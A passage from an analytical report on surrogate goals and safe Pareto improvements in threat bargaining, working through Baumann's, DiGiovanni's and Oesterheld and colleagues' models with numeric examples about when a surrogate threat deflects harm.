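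Oesterheld and Conitzer call both assumptions weak but say where they could fail. Dropping the inferior options becomes doubtful if the commissions can make further commitments, delegate to others or play repeatedly. For example, an unarmed policy that loses a single round may be worthwhile over many. The assumption about structure ignores names and context, which can matter a great deal. Schelling showed that people often coordinate on whatever option stands out, even if the payoffs do not favour it. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that relevant context should count as part of the game, but they do not model it. In the desert case, the assumption about structure implies that a general told to regard a shouting match as a war will be as cautious about it as he would be about a war.

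If both commissions played the game's one symmetric equilibrium, each would demand the desert a quarter of the time, and war would follow one time in sixteen. The agreement would then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer do not rely on this calculation, because they doubt that anyone can predict how commissions will choose in games with several equilibria.

#### Making the agreement hold

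Each country's instruction has to depend on the other's. If one country disarmed unconditionally, the other could send its army and take the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore have each country submit a program that can read the other's. Each program tells the commission to play the harmless version if the other program is analogous, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. Neither country gains by submitting a different program. More generally, they prove that for any safe Pareto improvement, some set of such programs sustains it, provided that the default play gives each side at least what it could secure if the other tried to minimize its payoff.

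It may be hard to show that a commission really treats a quarrel as a war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that this seems to require a clear view of how the representative makes decisions, which nobody has if the decisions are made in people's heads. They look instead for promises that outsiders can check by watching what the players do. The simplest is *disarmament*, a promise not to take certain actions. In their example, a lawyer negotiating a contract publicly promises not to hide loopholes in it. The other side then no longer insists on a simple contract, and each side's payoff rises by 1 whatever they demand.

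A *token game* lets players keep their bargaining postures but changes the consequences. Sauerberg and Oesterheld imagine two countries disputing a seaway opened by melting ice. If both send their navies, each gets −10. If one sends its navy and the other only announces a claim, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. If both only announce claims, each gets 2. Each country may expect to get 5, so no fixed settlement will satisfy them both. Instead, they agree that each will write "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper and that they will reveal their papers at the same time. They then carry out the real outcome, or the lottery over real outcomes, that they chose in advance for that combination.

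The lotteries turn every original payoff v into 0.6v + 2. If both countries write "navy", each gets −4 instead of −10. If only one does, it still gets 5, and the other gets 2 instead of 0. If both write "announcement", each gets 3.2 instead of 2. Since the structure of the game is unchanged, the countries should write on paper what they would otherwise have done at sea. The −4 comes from an even chance of a real naval war, so this token game halves the risk of war after a clash of claims.

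In the more recent *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let the players sell outsiders a financial security whose value depends on the result of the token game. Safe Pareto improvements then exist in essentially every game in which the players' interests are not directly opposed, though the players must still be able to commit jointly before the game begins.

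#### What the threatener has to agree to

A one-sided surrogate goal requires much less of the threatener. He has to know about the goal and believe the agent really has it, but he doesn't have to sign anything, reveal his identity or submit to an enforcer. Blackmailers often depend on anonymity, and no court will enforce a contract about which death threats are permissible.

Bob also needs a reason to sign the agreement. In the Demand Game, war is bad for both countries, so both gain by replacing it. But if carrying out the sphere threat is as bad for Bob as killing Alice, he expects 52 with or without the agreement, and by signing he only gives up an option. Alice would have to offer him either a surrogate threat that is easier for him to carry out, which is the first remedy again, or a payment, which looks a lot like giving in to a threat he has not yet made.

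One side can sometimes make a change like this alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example with two robots that share a resource. By default, the first robot steals from the resource and the second guards it closely, which slows both robots' work. The first robot's owner can commit it not to steal and adjust its goals so that the remaining choice, which project to work on, has the same structure as before. The second robot then does better by allowing free access, and the second robot's owner gains 1 in every case without having promised anything. Like a cheaper surrogate threat, this gain gives the uncommitted side a positive reason to change its behaviour. But if the second owner could have stayed out of the interaction, the extra 1 might also have drawn them in, just as cheap toy guns draw in more bandits.

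### When a margin attracts more threats

A margin that deflects threats can therefore be worth having even if it increases their number. Suppose that the number of threats is multiplied by v and that a share d of them goes to the surrogate. For every threat the target used to face, it now faces v(1 − d) original threats. If these are carried out as often as before, realized harm falls whenever

v(1 − d) < 1.

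With 30% more threats and four in five deflected, v is 1.3, d is 0.8 and v(1 − d) is 0.26. Realized harm per former threat falls from 200 to 52. Concession losses rise from 60 to 78, because there are more threats and the target concedes just as often when they are against the surrogate. The target's total loss halves, from 260 to 130.

If the target deflected only one threat in five and the increase stayed the same, the product would be 1.04 and harm would rise slightly, to 208. At v = 1.3, harm falls only if the target deflects more than about 23% of threats.

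The test leaves out concessions, so it is too lenient for a target that also cares about its money. With d at 0.8, realized harm stays below its old level until threats become five times as common, but the target's total loss exceeds its old level of 260 once they become more than 2.6 times as common. Even a surrogate that deflected every threat would increase the total loss if threats became more than about 4.3 times as common. A designer who considers carried-out threats catastrophic and concessions a nuisance could reasonably accept the fivefold limit.

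A 30% increase is a pessimistic assumption for a small discount, since even a free surrogate threat added only 15% in the earlier example. The source of the extra threats also matters. If they are all new, the target's concessions go to people who would otherwise have threatened no one. If threateners have instead turned away from victims without a surrogate goal, those victims are spared. In the example, assuming that the other victims resemble the target, the additional 0.3 threats would have caused them an average harm of 60, so total harm falls from 260 to 52.

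## When one threat costs more to carry out than the other

To make the sphere cost Bob slightly less than killing her, Alice must know what each would cost him. Those costs depend on criminal law, the price of platinum and how other people treat a known killer. All of these can change after she chooses a surrogate goal, and only Bob can judge some of them.

### Differences that everyone can see

As before, if the sphere costs Bob 80, he goes back to threatening Alice's life, because the death threat is worth 52 to him and the sphere threat only 44. If the sphere costs him only 20, he switches to the sphere threat, but threatening Alice is then worth 56, so more people will want to do it.

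Making threats against the surrogate too costly to carry out does far more damage than making them not costly enough. With the sphere at 80, or even at 41, Alice still suffers the full realized harm of 200 and loses 260 per threat. With the sphere at 20, the realized harm disappears. If the fixed costs of potential threateners are spread evenly between 0 and 100, as in the earlier example, she faces about 8% more threats, and her losses from concessions rise from 60 to about 65. A designer who is unsure of the costs should therefore err toward a surrogate that takes too little to threaten.

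Baumann points out that Bob may find creating the platinum sphere more attractive than killing Alice because death threats are illegal. Bob would also have to fear Alice's friends if he killed her, whereas hardly anyone would object to the sphere.

The price of materials, however, tends to make the surrogate threat more expensive to carry out. A solid platinum sphere 42.82 cm across would weigh about 880 kilograms, and at $1,000 an ounce the metal alone would cost some $28 million. Bob could later melt the sphere down and sell the platinum, so he would lose mainly the interest, the foundry's bill and any fall in the price, but he would need the money up front. Baumann adds that advances in mining could make such spheres easy to produce, that demand for platinum elsewhere could make them hard to produce, and that circumstances differ between threateners. A refinery owner might be able to make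 one cheaply, while a mugger could not make one at all.

Baumann's remedy is a surrogate whose vulnerability to threats varies with circumstances in the same way as the original goal's. Alice could adopt what he calls a "surrogate goal function", a rule that assigns a surrogate to each set of circumstances so that threatening her stays as attractive as it was. If the price of platinum doubled, for instance, she could come to dread a 34 cm sphere, which contains half the metal, as much as she used to dread the larger one.

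The remedy is in tension with another of Baumann's requirements, that Bob should not be able to violate both goals at once. Suppose Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder. Bob's cost of violating that goal would perfectly track his cost of killing her, even as laws and weapon prices changed, but only because killing her would violate it. A threat against a useful surrogate goal has to have the same costs as the original threat but involve a different act.

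The costs also differ when one act puts pressure on several people. Baumann imagines that Alice has relatives who don't want her to die, and that each adopts a different surrogate goal. Suppose Bob demands 100 from each of two relatives, who decide together and give in 60% of the time. He can pressure both by threatening Alice, which costs him 40 if he has to follow through. That threat is worth 120 − 0.2 × 40 = 112. If he threatens their surrogate goals instead, he has to carry out two threats at 40 each, and the pair is worth 104.

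To prevent this, Baumann proposes that people with similar original goals adopt similar surrogates, and people with different goals adopt different ones. He doubts they could easily coordinate on this, because the choice of surrogate is arbitrary and no scheme is the obvious one. Some people might also prefer to deviate, since a rare surrogate goal may attract fewer threats, and sharing a surrogate with powerful allies may help if they can suppress such threats altogether.

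### Burning what the threatener would have spent

Money is more practical than platinum, and Oesterheld and colleagues match the two threats by how much the threatener would spend. They instruct a language model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 of his own money exactly as it would treat him spending $1,000 to harm the user. The model is to consider how much harm the same sum could have done and to ignore any loss the burning causes the user.

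This comes close to Baumann's surrogate goal function. If advertising became twice as effective, an agent that followed the instructions would take a threat to burn $100 correspondingly more seriously, without anyone having to adjust the surrogate. A rival who wanted to raise the stakes could threaten to burn more.

In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' scenarios, an airline wants Miami International Airport to reduce its landing fees by $30,000. The airline can threaten to cancel its flights between Miami and Fairbanks, which would cost it $100,000 and the airport $6.5 million a year. Or it can threaten to burn $100,000. Carrying out either threat would cost the airline the same amount, provided that cancelling the route costs it nothing beyond the $100,000.

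Carrying out a threat often has downsides beyond the money spent. When Oesterheld and colleagues explain surrogate goals to the model that writes their scenarios, they use a threatener who could hire an assassin for $50,000 or burn $50,000. They require him to be at least indifferent between the two, and they set aside his risk of going to prison. To add that risk to the base case, suppose the 40 is the assassin's fee and the risk of prison is as bad for Bob as losing another 60. Carrying out the death threat is then the equivalent of losing 100, and making the threat is worth 40 to him. A threat to burn 40 is worth 52. Bob switches to threatening to burn money, as Alice hoped, but threatening her is now 30% more attractive to him than before she had a surrogate goal.

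Matching the two threats in money can also make the surrogate threat too expensive. In another example from the same work, a bestselling author wants her publisher to add $300,000 to her promotion budget. Leaving the publisher would cost her $500,000, so she instead threatens to burn $500,000. But she can give up $500,000 of future income without having it in the bank, and if she would have to borrow the money to burn it, leaving is the easier threat to carry out. Burned money is also gone for good, whereas the airline might restore its route the following year or use the aircraft elsewhere, and someone who spends $20,000 on a lawsuit may win it back.

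Oesterheld and colleagues label scenarios that give no information, or only very vague information, about what the threat would cost the threatener. In these scenarios, an agent can still recognise that someone is threatening to burn $5,000, but without a cost figure to match, it cannot tell which original threat to compare it with.

Theorists avoid these difficulties by letting players burn utility, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld do when players commit to destroying part of their own payoffs. In one of their games, an outcome that gives the players 4 and 0 has to become one that gives them 5 and 0 in the improved game. The players agree to play another outcome that gives them 5 each, and the second player burns his entire 5. The match is exact because utility already includes everything the players care about. By contrast, a designer has to name a sum in dollars, and the sum that is as bad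 to lose as a one-in-ten chance of prison is much larger for a millionaire than for someone who is broke.

### Costs that only the threatener knows

Alice may have no way of finding out how rich Bob is, how likely he thinks he is to be caught or how cheaply he can get platinum. As Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, the surrogate may therefore look like the better target given what Alice knows, even though the original goal is the better target given what Bob knows. Bob then threatens her life. He would still threaten the surrogate instead if it were attractive enough, but making it so would weaken Alice's bargaining position.

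Baumann examines the trade-off in *Surrogate goals and private information*. (He covers a threatener's uncertainty about how vulnerable each goal is in a separate note.) Only the threatener knows his payoff θ from carrying out a threat. With a surrogate goal there are two such payoffs, θ_O for an original threat and θ_S for a surrogate threat, which does the target no harm by its original values when carried out.

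Both payoffs include the effect on the threatener's reputation and the reactions of third parties, so a high θ means he loses little by carrying out the threat. Baumann assumes that the threatener fully believes in the surrogate goal. He therefore threatens the surrogate if θ_S is higher than θ_O, and the original goal otherwise. The saving is p × T × P(θ_S > θ_O), as reported earlier.

To estimate what the target loses in exchange, Baumann uses the Nash bargaining rule. He needs a measure of how credible the threat is. He calls it α, but here it will be k, because DiGiovanni uses α for the ratio between the costs of two threats. If the talks fail, the target expects −kT and the threatener expects kθ, where k lies between 0 and 1. A settlement at R therefore leaves the target better off than failure by kT + (−R), or kT − R, and the threatener better off by R − kθ. The Nash solution here makes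 these two gains equal:

R = k(T + θ)/2.

A threatener who switches from threatening the original goal to threatening the surrogate replaces θ_O with θ_S, so his demand rises by k(θ_S − θ_O)/2. If he does not switch, nothing changes. The target's average loss is k/2 times the average of θ_S − θ_O, with negative differences counted as zero.

In his example, Baumann draws θ_O from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. He draws θ_S independently from the same distribution shifted by μ, so μ is the surrogate's average advantage for the threatener.

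| Average advantage of the surrogate (μ) | Share of threats deflected | Bargaining loss, before multiplying by k/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 2.05 |

A surrogate that is neutral on average (μ = 0) deflects only half of the threats, because the original threat costs the other half of threateners less to carry out. The target still loses something, because the threateners who switch have a better threat than before and demand more. Raising μ from 0 to 1 deflects another 26% of threats and adds 0.64 to the target's loss, while raising it from 1 to 2 deflects another 16% and adds 0.85.

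Apart from the figures in that table, the calculations from here on are this report's own. In the base case, suppose the standard deviation is 10 units of cost and k is 0.5. If Alice raises the sphere's average advantage from 0 to 20, she avoids another 84 in realized harm by Baumann's formula and loses a little under 4 to higher demands, so under these assumptions she should be generous with the advantage.

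Baumann warns that for some values of T, p and his credibility constant, a surrogate goal may not be worthwhile at any degree of attractiveness, although he expects the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks when T is large. The warning is too pessimistic even for his own example. A surrogate goal makes the target better off whenever p × T is greater than k/2 times the average advantage among the threateners who switch. In the base case p × T is 200, so that average would have to exceed 800, twenty times Bob's cost of killing Alice. As μ falls below zero, the few threateners who still switch gain less and less by doing so. A sufficiently unattractive surrogate therefore always leaves the target slightly better off, though it deflects hardly any threats.

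### Who carries out a death threat

A more serious problem is that Baumann multiplies the share of deflected threats by p, a fixed chance that a threat is carried out, as if the deflected threats were a random sample. But a threatener in his game follows through only if θ is at least zero, so the people who would carry out a death threat are those with a high θ_O. They are also the least likely to find the sphere more attractive.

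In Baumann's example with μ at 0, half of all threateners have a positive θ_O, so without a surrogate goal, half of all refused death threats end in a death. Once Alice adopts the sphere, half of the threateners switch to threatening it. Three quarters of those who still threaten her life have a positive θ_O, because many of the bluffers have switched. The chance that a refused threat ends in her death is now 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, which is a quarter lower than before. In the base case, the realized harm falls from 200 to 150. Baumann's formula implies that both the chance and the harm fall by half, which would bring the harm to 100.

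The result gets much worse if threateners usually dislike following through. In a footnote, Baumann grants that it would be more realistic for θ_O to be negative with high probability, but he sets its mean to 0 "without loss of generality". This doesn't affect which threat Bob will make, since that depends only on the difference between θ_S and θ_O. However, it does affect whether he will carry the threat out, which depends on the sign of θ.

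If both means are −2, only 2.3% of threateners would carry out a death threat. Half of all threateners still switch to the sphere, so Baumann's measure is unchanged, but almost all of those who switch were bluffing about killing Alice. The sphere deflects about 1% of the death threats that would have been carried out.

This holds for any continuous distribution, not just the normal, as long as the two payoffs are drawn from it independently. The surrogate then deflects a share of the dangerous threats equal to half the proportion of threateners who would follow through. If 10% would follow through, it deflects 5% of the dangerous threats. The target's bargaining loss is as large as before, because it depends only on the difference between the payoffs.

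How much this matters depends on why threats get carried out. If the threatener has bound himself in advance, as in the base case, and a device carries out half of all refused threats however hard they are for him to carry out, the threats carried out are typical of refused threats and Baumann's fixed p is correct. Real threateners probably fall somewhere in between, since a person who finds killing easy has less to lose by binding himself to do it.

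### Costs that rise and fall together

Most of the harm in these examples arises because Bob's payoffs from carrying out the two threats are independent. Suppose instead that his payoff from making the sphere is always 0.1 higher than his payoff from killing Alice. His payoffs are as private as before, and Alice still can't tell whether he would carry out his threat. But he always prefers making the sphere, so she deflects every threat, including those he would have carried out. Her bargaining loss before scaling is 0.1.

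Baumann concludes that, with private information, a target cannot both make the bargaining loss arbitrarily small and keep a high probability of deflection. This is true if the two payoffs vary independently, but if one threat's advantage over the other is constant, the target can make that advantage as small as it likes. Alice only needs to know which threat Bob would lose less by carrying out, not how much he would lose from either.

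Real costs will lie between these extremes. The next table compares independent payoffs with payoffs that have a correlation of 0.9. All standard deviations are 1, and μ is again the surrogate's average advantage. The third and fourth columns count only the original threats that the threatener would have carried out after a refusal.

| μ and correlation | All threats deflected | Dangerous threats deflected, mean θ_O of 0 | Dangerous threats deflected, mean θ_O of −2 | Loss before multiplying by k/2 |
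|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, independent | 50% | 25% | 1% | 0.56 |
| 1, independent | 76% | 58% | 10% | 1.20 |
| 2, independent | 92% | 85% | 36% | 2.05 |
| 0, correlation 0.9 | 50% | 43% | 29% | 0.18 |
| 1, correlation 0.9 | 99% | 98% | 96% | 1.00 |

With independent payoffs and reluctant threateners, an average advantage of 2 still leaves nearly two thirds of the dangerous threats aimed at the original goal. With a correlation of 0.9, an advantage of 1 deflects 96% of them, and the target gives up less in bargaining. Correlation alone is not enough, because at μ = 0 the threateners still split evenly between the two goals. But a designer who has to choose should care more about correlating the two costs than about making their averages equal, because a modest advantage is enough once the costs are closely correlated.

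This counts in favour of burning money when the threatener would have to pay to carry out the original threat. Burning $100 is as hard for a rival as spending $100 on advertising, whether he is short of cash or would barely miss the money, so the two threats match without his having to reveal his finances.

Reputation may also make the two threats similarly worthwhile for Bob to carry out. If he wants future victims to know that he keeps his word, making a sphere after a refusal could serve him as well as killing someone, provided those victims understand why he made it. The sphere would not help him if he wants a reputation for violence.

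The costs of the two threats match least well for threateners who already own the means of doing harm. In one scenario by Oesterheld and colleagues, a crime syndicate threatens to force a resident out of her home unless she stops helping the police. The eviction would cost the syndicate about $10,000 and her about $50,000. Suppose that most syndicates would have to pay the $10,000, but that one already employs the right men and could do it for $2,000. That syndicate would have little reason to burn $10,000 instead, so a surrogate goal based on the average syndicate's cost would fail to deflect the threat from the syndicate most likely to carry it out.

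The resident's agent could do better with a surrogate that uses up the same resources, such as those men spending the same number of days digging a hole and filling it in again. Both threats would then be easy to carry out for a syndicate with idle men, and expensive for one that had to hire them. But the digging still wouldn't carry the risk of arrest. The agent could ask the syndicate to burn some money as well to make up for that risk, but the syndicate has a better idea than the agent of how likely the police are to come.

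## When harming the original values brings the threatener something more

Even if digging the hole cost the syndicate exactly as much as evicting the resident, it would rather evict her. It gains nothing from the hole, but once she has left the neighbourhood she can no longer tell the police what goes on there, which gives the syndicate much of what it demanded.

Let g be what the threatener gains from the harm itself. He gets it only when he carries out an original threat, so

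V_O = qR − (1 − q)e(c − g).

If g is 10 in the base case, V_O rises from 52 to 54, while V_S stays at 52. Bob therefore threatens Alice's original values instead of the sphere, and her average realized harm returns to 200, although both threats cost the same to carry out and she responds to both in the same way.

She can restore the tie by choosing a surrogate that takes less to threaten, or by giving in to surrogate threats more often.

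| Benefit from the harm (g) | V_O | Cost of a surrogate threat that ties | Or: chance of giving in to a surrogate threat that costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 54 | 30 | 61.7% |
| 20 | 56 | 20 | 63.3% |
| 40 | 60 | 0 | 66.7% |

To deflect the threat, Alice has to make threatening the surrogate goal slightly better for the threatener than threatening her original values. At g = 10, she can do this by giving in more often, which raises her average concession loss from 60 to about 62 and saves her 200. At g = 40, lowering the cost of the surrogate threat no longer helps, because even at zero cost it only ties with the threat against her original values.

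DiGiovanni's argument for concession equivalence uses the threatener's whole utility from carrying out a threat, so it already accounts for g. An agent that followed it would take a threat to burn just under 30 as seriously as a death threat that costs Bob 40 and gives him back 10. Oesterheld and colleagues match only what the threatener spends, so their agent would take a threat as seriously as the death threat only if Bob threatened to burn the full 40. Bob would therefore decline the exchange.

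A benefit of 10 makes no difference if the original threat also carries a risk of prison that Bob counts as a loss of 60. Side benefits therefore matter most when the threatened act is legal, such as resigning or undercutting a competitor.

### Disabling the target or removing a rival

Some harms leave the target less able to resist. In Baumann's example, a man in a fight claims to mind a light tap on the chest more than a punch in the face. Unlike a tap, a punch may knock him unconscious, and then he cannot fight back. If a punch has a one-in-four chance of knocking him out, and a knockout is worth 40 to his opponent, g is 10.

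Baumann thinks it would be hard to simulate such an effect credibly. The caravan guards attempt this when they play dead after a foam dart hits them. To match the effect of the punch, the man would have to drop out of the fight after one tap in four. The surrogate would spare him only the injury, because he would still lose the fight. His opponent would also have to trust him to stay down, which wouldn't be necessary if he were unconscious.

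A company can gain business by harming a competitor. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' scenarios, a corporation called Tech Titan threatens to sabotage a startup's AI development unless the startup stops poaching its employees. The sabotage would cost Tech Titan about $1 million, and Tech Titan estimates that not complying would cost the startup $5 million. If Tech Titan gains a fifth of what the startup loses, the sabotage pays for itself (leaving aside the risk of prosecution), and burning any amount of money would leave Tech Titan worse off than the sabotage would.

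The advertising example has the same weakness. If $100 of hostile advertising wins the rival $25 of new business, the advertising costs him only $75 on net, so he would rather advertise than burn $100. The agent could agree to treat a threat to burn slightly less than $75 as seriously as the threat to advertise. But it would first have to estimate how many customers would switch, and the rival has reason to exaggerate that number, because a higher estimate would let him threaten to burn less money.

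Once g exceeds c, the threatener wants to do the harm whether or not anyone gives in. Oesterheld and colleagues tell their model that it can be rational for a business owner to give in to a competitor who threatens to open a store nearby and undercut him unless he grants a 15% discount. If the store would make money, this is a warning in Schelling's sense, and the discount pays the competitor to forgo a profit. The owner may be wise to pay, but a surrogate goal cannot protect him, because adopting one would not make the competitor want the store any less.

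### Wanting the harm or the goods

A surrogate goal can deflect a threat only if the threatener would carry out the threatened act solely because the target dislikes it. A single robbery can include acts that meet this condition and acts that don't. Bandits shoot at a caravan's guards because the guards do not want to be shot, so a toy gun can replace a real one if the guards adopt the surrogate goal of not being shot with it. But the bandits take the goods because they want them, so they would not accept a crate of rubbish instead, even if the caravan came to value it.

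Sometimes the threatened act would itself give the threatener what they demand. In another of Oesterheld and colleagues' scenarios, a general tells the government of a small republic to hand over the national treasury or face a military coup. The coup would cost him about $1 million, but if it succeeded he would have the treasury anyway. In the base case, an act with an even chance of securing the demanded 100 has a g of 50, which is more than it costs, so a threatener like the general might reasonably skip the threat and carry out the act.

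Oesterheld and colleagues give a threatener "known for being vindictive" as an example of information that makes a threat especially credible. A vindictive person's threat is credible because he would enjoy carrying it out, and for the same reason he is reluctant to threaten something else. In Baumann's model with private information, the threatener follows through only if doing so is in his own interest. If his only reason to follow through is that he enjoys the target's suffering, he would not carry out a threat to make a sphere, and a target who knew this would ignore the threat. If every threatener gains something from the harm and is otherwise indifferent between the two threats, the chance that he prefers the surrogate is zero, and so is the saving in Baumann's formula.

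A spiteful Bob might still settle for the sphere if Alice truly dreads it, since he could then enjoy her horror. An agent that only translates surrogate threats into ordinary ones and responds accordingly would disappoint him. Most threateners need only that the target respond equally to both kinds of threat, but a spiteful one also wants to cause distress, so it matters to him whether the target cares about the surrogate goal.

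### Threats that reach several people

With two relatives, a death threat against Alice was worth 8 more to Bob than separate threats against the relatives' private surrogates, and each additional relative adds another 8 to the difference. With four relatives, the death threat is worth 240 − 8 = 232, and the separate threats are worth 4 × 52 = 208 in total. If Bob has time for only one threat before somebody calls the police, the death threat is still worth 232, but a threat against one relative's surrogate is worth only 52.

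If the whole family dreaded the same sphere, one threat would again affect all of them. But people whose goals overlap only partly have a reason not to share a surrogate, because they could lose resources to threats that would otherwise have been aimed mostly at others. Baumann's scheme of similar surrogates for similar goals can be stated exactly as an isometric mapping, in which the further apart two people's goals are, the further apart their surrogates are.

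One such mapping assigns surrogates to the things people value instead of to the people. Suppose a sphere stands for Alice's life and a cube for her firm. Her mother would dread the sphere, while her business partner would dread the cube and, to the extent that he is fond of Alice, the sphere too. Everyone's new values would then follow the same pattern as their old ones, so a threat involving the sphere would affect the same people as a threat to kill Alice.

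However, everyone would have to use the same list of objects. Baumann notes that people who want the same surrogate must talk to each other or all hit on an option that stands out, whereas people who want different ones can each pick a long random number on their own. Baumann suggests, while granting that this is debatable, that people's anger when someone burns their flag or holy book works like a surrogate goal for the success of their country or religion. If so, people already coordinate through tradition, since everyone in a country knows which flag to care about.

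Burning money stands out in the same way, but it may let one threat put pressure on too many agents at once. A threatener could tell a hundred businesses that he will burn the same $1,000 unless they all pay. Under Oesterheld and colleagues' instructions, each agent would react as though he meant to spend the full $1,000 on attacking its own user, even though that sum would buy enough hostile advertising to attack only one business. In base-case terms, each business would be worth nearly 60 to him instead of 52, and he would need only $1,000 in total. The agents could correct for this by dividing the sum by the number of businesses threatened, if they could find out how many there were.

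#### Leaving the shared surrogate

Even a family that had agreed on a sphere might not keep to it, because each member is tempted, as Baumann feared, to switch to a rarer surrogate and let the others deal with Bob. Suppose Alice's brother switches. A threat against the sphere now reaches three people and is worth 180 − 8 = 172 to Bob. A separate threat against the brother's surrogate adds 52, for a total of 224. The death threat still reaches all four and is worth 232, so Bob goes back to it.

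The brother therefore gains only if Bob overlooks him or thinks he isn't worth the trouble. If Bob is well informed, the brother faces the same demand as before, and his sister's life is at risk again. The family cannot easily make up for his departure with a cheaper sphere, because even if the sphere cost Bob nothing, he would expect 180 + 52 = 232, no more than he expects from the death threat.

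#### Third parties

The original threat may also affect someone from whom the threatener demands nothing. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an interaction in which one player's ordinary threat against a second player also affects a third, while a simple surrogate threat does not. They don't work through an example, but their airline scenario provides one. If the airline threatens to cancel its flights between Miami and Fairbanks, the Fairbanks airport has a reason to urge the Miami airport to lower its fees, but it has no reason to get involved if the airline threatens to burn $100,000 instead.

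Suppose such pressure raises the chance that the target gives in to the original threat from 0.6 to 0.65. In the base case, V_O is then 65 − 7 = 58, and a surrogate threat that succeeds 60% of the time would have to cost less than 10 to compete. A third party can affect the threatener's payoff more than g does because the pressure works as soon as he makes the threat. He receives g only in the one case in five in which he carries the threat out. (Third parties can also take the target's side, as Alice's friends would, which makes the surrogate more attractive.)

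Oesterheld and colleagues say that it is much harder to tell how the agent should behave in such cases. They suggest directly measuring how much other agents can extract from the agent with each kind of threat. That would show the effect of pressure from Fairbanks, but not g, which the threatener collects after a refusal and which need not come from anything the agent controls.

### Threatening both goals at once

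Bob does not have to choose between Alice's two goals. He can threaten to kill her and make the sphere. If carrying out both threats costs him 80, the combined threat is worth

100q − 0.5 × 80 × (1 − q) = 140q − 40.

The combined threat is worth more to him than the 52 he expects from a single threat if the chance that Alice gives in is above about 0.657. If that chance stays at 0.6, the combined threat is worth only 44.

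Under the simple rule for giving in, the second threat would not change Alice's decision when the demand is 100, because she already expects to lose 500 by refusing a single threat. But it can let Bob demand more. A single threat supports demands of just under 500, while both threats support demands of just under 1,000 if Alice minds the sphere as much as death and adds the two losses together. If she can pay but still refuses 40% of the time, Bob's best single threat is worth 300 − 8 = 292 and his best combined threat is worth 600 − 16 = 584.

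This would be worse for Alice than having no surrogate. Her average concession loss would double from 300 to 600, and she would still face the full realized harm of 200. Making her care more about the sphere than about her life would not prevent this outcome because, as Baumann notes, Bob may want the biggest threat he can make.

Under Baumann's requirement that no single act violate both goals, Bob loses 80 instead of 40 when he violates them. He does so only one time in five, so his expected payoff falls from 592 to 584, and he still prefers the combined threat.

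Baumann's other safeguard, which lets Bob make a stronger threat with a bigger sphere, can work. Suppose Alice's dread is proportional to the sphere's volume. A sphere about 54 cm across has twice the volume of the original, so she dreads it twice as much. If platinum costs Bob 40 for each 1,000 units of dread, the larger sphere costs him 80, the same as the combined threat, so he is indifferent between them. At 39 per 1,000, the larger sphere costs 78 and the combined threat costs 79, so he threatens only the sphere.

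An unlimited surrogate with a small discount therefore removes Bob's incentive to combine the two threats, provided that Alice's dread grows at least as fast as his cost. If her dread were proportional to the sphere's diameter, a sphere she dreaded twice as much would cost Bob about eight times as much, because it would need eight times the metal. He would then add the death threat instead. He would also add it if he ran out of money for platinum, or if killing her brought him a benefit of 10. With that benefit, the combination would cost him a net 69, compared with 78 for the larger sphere.

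The unlimited surrogate has its own drawback. Under the simple rule, Bob could get at most 500 from Alice by threatening only her life, but with a big enough sphere he could get everything she owns. With a sphere ten times the original volume, he could demand almost 5,000. This is less of a problem for a business whose losses keep growing with the size of the attack, since ordinary threats against it can also grow.

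Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, has proposed the opposite remedy of cutting off the agent's utility function at some level so that threats cannot grow beyond it. Baumann leaves comparing the two proposals to future research. A cutoff has a clear advantage against combined threats. If Alice answered a threat against both goals as she would a threat against one, the combination would be worth 44 at a demand of 100, and she would refuse demands above 500 whatever Bob added.

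Building such a cap into her values would be dangerous. If the sphere alone reached the cap, she would have no reason to avoid death once it existed. The cap should apply only to how she responds to threats. For instance, she could treat a combined threat as equal to the more serious of its two parts. Bob would then gain nothing by adding one threat to the other. But if killing her still brought him 10, and making the sphere were not cheaper by as much, he would threaten her life alone.

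## When the threatener cannot see or does not believe the surrogate goal

So far we have assumed that Bob knows exactly what Alice dreads. But as Baumann points out, he can only act on what he believes about her. A dread of platinum spheres is hard to believe, and if Bob thinks she made it up, he will expect her to ignore a threat to make a sphere and will threaten her life instead.

### What doubt costs

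Let b be the probability, in Bob's eyes, that the surrogate goal is real. Suppose Alice gives in to a sphere threat 60% of the time if the goal is real and never if it is not. For Bob, the chance of success is then bq, and the sphere threat is worth

V_S = bqR − (1 − bq)ec.

At b = 0.9, Bob expects to succeed 54% of the time, so V_S is 54 − 0.46 × 0.5 × 40 = 44.8, while the death threat is still worth 52. A one-in-ten doubt is therefore enough to make Bob threaten Alice's life again, and the realized harm returns to 200 even though her surrogate goal is genuine.

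DiGiovanni would compensate threateners for this risk by setting α above 1. In the base case the compensation has to be large, with α at about 4.6, because the two threats are equally attractive to the threatener only when the cost of carrying out the sphere threat falls from 40 to about 8.7. An agent with that policy would take a threat to burn $100 as seriously as a threat to spend $460 on hostile advertising.

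Reducing what Bob loses by carrying out sphere threats can offset only a little doubt. It saves him at most 8, his expected loss from carrying out death threats, while doubt reduces the concessions he expects by 60 × (1 − b). Once b is below about 0.867, that reduction exceeds 8, and he prefers the death threat even if he would lose nothing by carrying out the sphere threat. Alice can offset more doubt by giving in to sphere threats more often.

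| Bob's belief that the goal is real (b) | V_S if the sphere costs 40 | Cost of the sphere that ties | α | Or: how often Alice must give in to sphere threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 51.3 | 36.5 | 1.1 | 60.6% |
| 95% | 48.4 | 23.3 | 1.7 | 63.2% |
| 90% | 44.8 | 8.7 | 4.6 | 66.7% |
| 80% | 37.6 | none | none | 75% |
| 60% | 23.2 | none | none | 100% |

At b = 0.9, giving in two times in three raises Alice's concession loss from 60 to about 67 and saves her 200. But Bob also has to believe that she gives in at that rate. A threatener who never doubted her would also now expect 60 from a sphere threat instead of 52.

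Baumann notes that if Bob wrongly believes Alice's surrogate goal is fake, she is at least no worse off than she would be without one.

### Why the threatener has reason to doubt

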